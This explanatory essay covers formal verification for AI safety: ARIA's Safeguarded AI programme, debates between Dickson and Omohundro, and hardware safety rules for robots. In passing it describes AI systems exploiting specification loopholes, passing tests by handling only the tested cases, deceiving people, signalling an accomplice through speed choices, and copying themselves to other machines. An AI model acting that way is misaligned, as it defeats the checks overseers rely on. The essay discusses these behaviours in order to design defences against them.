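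The programme changed course in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so there was little point in paying a team to train specialised ones. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that training to software tools for modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

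The first application is cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading example was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. There is some evidence that this can work. In an earlier programme by DARPA, the US military's research agency, verified software such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

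According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Nora Ammann has taken over as director and Dalrymple is now an adviser. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* page still listed the programme as open in early December 2026, and the programme is due to end in 2027. The revised plan lists robots that work among people, processor designs and compilers only as possible applications. ARIA is therefore funding tools that could help build a verified robot, but building one is not its current goal.

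### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the Perseverance rover's software, but they had no proof that its landing on Mars would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

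Dickson also argues that the most serious AI threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The simulation of a body would also lack data about its starting state. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain. Dickson concludes that guarantees will at best cover rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods.

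Another objection is that a buyer can't easily tell whether a proof applies to the machine in front of them. The machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and checking for these could mean taking it apart.

#### The replies

Omohundro answered that engineers don't need to simulate everything. They use much simpler models to build bridges that last for centuries, and they can design new systems so that proofs about them are easy. For example, a DNA synthesiser could refuse every sequence that lacks a digital signature from a safety authority, rather than predict what the sequence does to a body. This makes the machine's rule simple, though somebody still has to decide which sequences to sign.

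David Manheim thought Dickson's criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's strongest claims was partly reasonable but uncharitable, and that it largely failed to address the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. Advocates had suggested narrower guarantees, such as synthesisers that can't make certain known pathogens and AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time.

The co-author adds in reply that an inexact model can still support a guarantee if its errors are on the cautious side. A model that only predicts that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is useful if the prediction is true and 50 degrees is safe. For DNA, one could check whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and it wouldn't cover Dickson's other example, somebody inserting a harmful sequence directly into human DNA.

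The comparison with bridges is weaker than it appears, because engineers' rules rely on the people who follow them wanting the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could look for a design that meets every rule but still collapses. Omohundro acknowledges a related problem under *Provably Safe AI*, in which an attacker tampers with the manufacture of steel beams, making the engineers' model false. He thinks the models have to include such attacks, which makes them much larger.

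#### What this means for a robot with one rule

Most of Dickson's objections are much weaker against the stopping rule than against a guarantee that AI will never cause harm. The rule's model is approximate but cautious. It also needs very little data, since the fixed-point circuit takes only 25 bits of input.

A robot moving at 1 metre per second that speeds up for 0.1 seconds and then brakes comes to rest after 0.65 seconds, so at that speed the rule never has to cover more than the next 0.65 seconds. The invariant extends the guarantee from that short period to a run of any length, but nobody knows a similar invariant for the effects of a virus over several years.

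Dickson writes that no engineered system has the kind of proof advocates want. VeriPhy's theorem for a real ground robot comes close to a counterexample, but it too is about a model rather than the physical robot.

The objection about identifying the machine applies fully to the robot. The co-author suggests cryptographic authentication. A chip could hold a secret key and use it to sign a statement of which rule it has loaded. This would show that the right chip is present, but not that its output wire is connected to the brakes. An inspector would still have to put an obstacle in front of the robot and see whether it stops.

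### A bet on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested a "provably unpickable" mechanical lock as a demonstration project. Hatfield-Dodds doubted that anyone would manage it and offered to bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000, which Goldhaber accepted.

Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a lock design proven impossible to pick mechanically and at least three working copies have been made. If such locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick one, and Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the experts can study it in advance.

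At these stakes, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is about 9%. He later put his chances below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months, but he did not concede. The bet is still open, as the first deadline is the end of December 2026.

A lock is a good test because, like the stopping rule, it combines a short requirement with a physical mechanism. It is harder than the stopping rule in one respect, because lockpickers search for whatever the model leaves out. One commenter asked whether an electronic key that senses the lock's parts and adjusts its shape would count as a pick. Omohundro would separate the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that nothing an attacker can reach contains information about the correct key.

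If nobody builds the lock in time, that will be weak evidence that it is impossible, because few people may have tried. It would be stronger evidence that such projects don't start quickly after somebody proposes them.

### When proofs become cheap

For decades, the main obstacle to formal verification was the amount of work it took, but AI is removing much of that work. In the November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported how often AI could write both a program and its proof when a person supplied only the specification.

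| Language | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Rust | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

Dafny's verifier fills in many proof steps itself, whereas a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of them, so these rates are not a ranking of the languages. On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

A faulty AI-written proof is less serious than a bug in ordinary AI-written code because the checker rejects it. The engineer loses computing time but knows that the program has no guarantee yet. Dalrymple argues that an AI model in training can pass a set of tests by handling only the cases in it, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

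The figures are a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since. The xv6 proof of 2026, most of which AI agents wrote, is better evidence of what is now possible. Dickson expected major help from AI to come only with superintelligence, which was too pessimistic about the proofs themselves. But he mainly doubted whether AI would help with models of the world and specifications, and success rates for proofs don't settle that.

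#### Choosing the rules

If AI writes the program and the proof, people mostly have to get the specification and the assumptions right. Ammann expects these to become the main things people have to trust. This makes careless specifications more dangerous, because an AI system that searches for any program that passes the checker may find one that uses a loophole. For example, if a specification forbids a robot from touching an obstacle while moving but defines obstacles as objects at least 10 centimetres high, a program that drives the robot over a hand on the floor could pass.

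Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A verified lock would have met the specification "no launch without the correct code" but would have given very little protection.

AI can help people find mistakes in a specification by showing them surprising situations that the specification allows. For example, it might show an engineer a delivery robot that touches nobody but parks across a fire exit. However much computing power is available, the engineer still has to decide whether to forbid this, and what the robot should do if it can't move away without breaking another rule.

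Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits. Young states that even simplified forms of one kind of self-checking are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This matters for a general system that must check the meaning of everything it does, but little for the stopping rule, whose proof already exists. Chip designers also routinely solve practical cases of NP-complete problems.

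### Which harms a rule in hardware could prevent

A chip in a robot can prevent a harm only if the harm occurs through something the chip controls and depends on something the chip can measure.

| Harm | What a rule in the robot's chip can do |
|---|---|
| Collision | Prevent it, if the sensors see the obstacle and the brakes work as assumed |
| Excess force | Limit motor current and speed |
| Misuse by the owner | Block forbidden movements, until the owner removes or deceives the chip |
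| Deception by the robot | Almost nothing |
| Harm through software alone | Nothing |

#### Force

A motor's turning force depends on its current, so the chip can limit how hard an arm pushes by limiting the current. To keep the push of a half-metre arm under 50 newtons, the joint must apply no more than 25 newton-metres beyond what it needs to hold the arm up. The chip also has to limit speed, because a moving arm carries energy into a collision even if the chip cuts the current at the moment of contact. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms carries 5 joules at 1 metre per second, but less than half a joule at 0.3 metres per second.

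Neither limit makes the arm safe if it holds a knife, because a push that is harmless with a flat hand can cause a deep wound with a blade. The chip would have to identify what the gripper is holding, which brings back the problem of recognition.

#### Misuse by the owner

The stopping rule applies whoever gives the command, so the robot stops even if its owner orders it to ram somebody. The rule doesn't prevent the owner from using permitted movements to deliver a bomb or film a neighbour. Another rule could keep the robot out of certain areas, but it couldn't detect bad intentions.

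The owner can also open the robot and tamper with its hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro's secure hardware erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. If the motors' electronics accept only commands signed with those keys, the robot won't move without its chip. An owner could still replace the electronics or build a robot from ordinary parts. Sending false distance readings over the laser scanner's cable might also defeat the protection. It therefore works best against careless owners and people who attack over a network.

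#### Deception and software

A robot that falsely tells somebody "the machine is switched off, you can reach in" may cause an injury without breaking any rule about its own movement. To block such lies, the chip would need a definition of deception and a way to predict what people will believe. For a similar reason, the 2024 paper's co-author thinks the approach is poorly suited to chatbots and better suited to areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids.

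A rule can at least limit hidden messages. If a robot may choose among 16 distinguishable speeds ten times a second, it can send an accomplice 40 bits a second, or about five letters. The co-author's reply suggests requiring a proof that the AI system's answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit.

An AI system can break into a bank's computers or copy itself to another machine without using the robot's motors. To address this, Tegmark and Omohundro would have the processors that run AI refuse to run any program without a proof of safety. This requires a specification of safe software, which is much harder to write than one for braking.

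### Who may change the rule

A rule built into a permanent circuit is hard to remove but also hard to correct. If the rule can change, somebody must decide who may change it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "meta-contracts", formal rules about changing other rules. A meta-contract could require a vote, or require every new rule to respect local law. They suggest that the highest-level meta-contract might encode basic human values, but nobody knows how to state those values precisely enough for a chip.

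For the stopping rule, the chip could treat stricter and looser versions differently. If every run that the new rule P′ allows is also a run of the old rule P, then

Tr(P′) ⊆ Tr(P)

and every safety property that the old rule guaranteed still holds. Take the robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared and suppose a smoother floor reduces this to 1.5. The required distance changes from

0.25v² + 0.15v + 0.0075

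to, with the numbers rounded up,

0.334v² + 0.167v + 0.0084

All three numbers have increased, so the new rule is stricter at every speed. The chip can confirm this with three comparisons and no further proof.

A robot should accept a change to its safety rule only while it is at rest. At 1 metre per second, the old rule guarantees 0.25 metres of room, but a robot that brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared needs 0.33 metres to stop. Even a stricter rule should need the owner's approval, because an attacker who enters enormous numbers can stop every robot in a hospital from moving.

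A looser rule needs more protection, so the chip could require digital signatures from two of three parties, such as the owner, the manufacturer and a public regulator, before accepting one. If thieves have an independent 1% chance of stealing each key, they have about a 0.03% chance of getting at least two. This doesn't help if two parties agree on a bad rule, for instance because a faster robot earns more and the regulator lacks the staff to check the new braking tests.

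Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally by collective deliberation. Ammann's plan includes research on how people affected by a specification can help choose it and later contest it. For a warehouse robot, those people include the workers who walk in front of it, and they hold none of the three keys.
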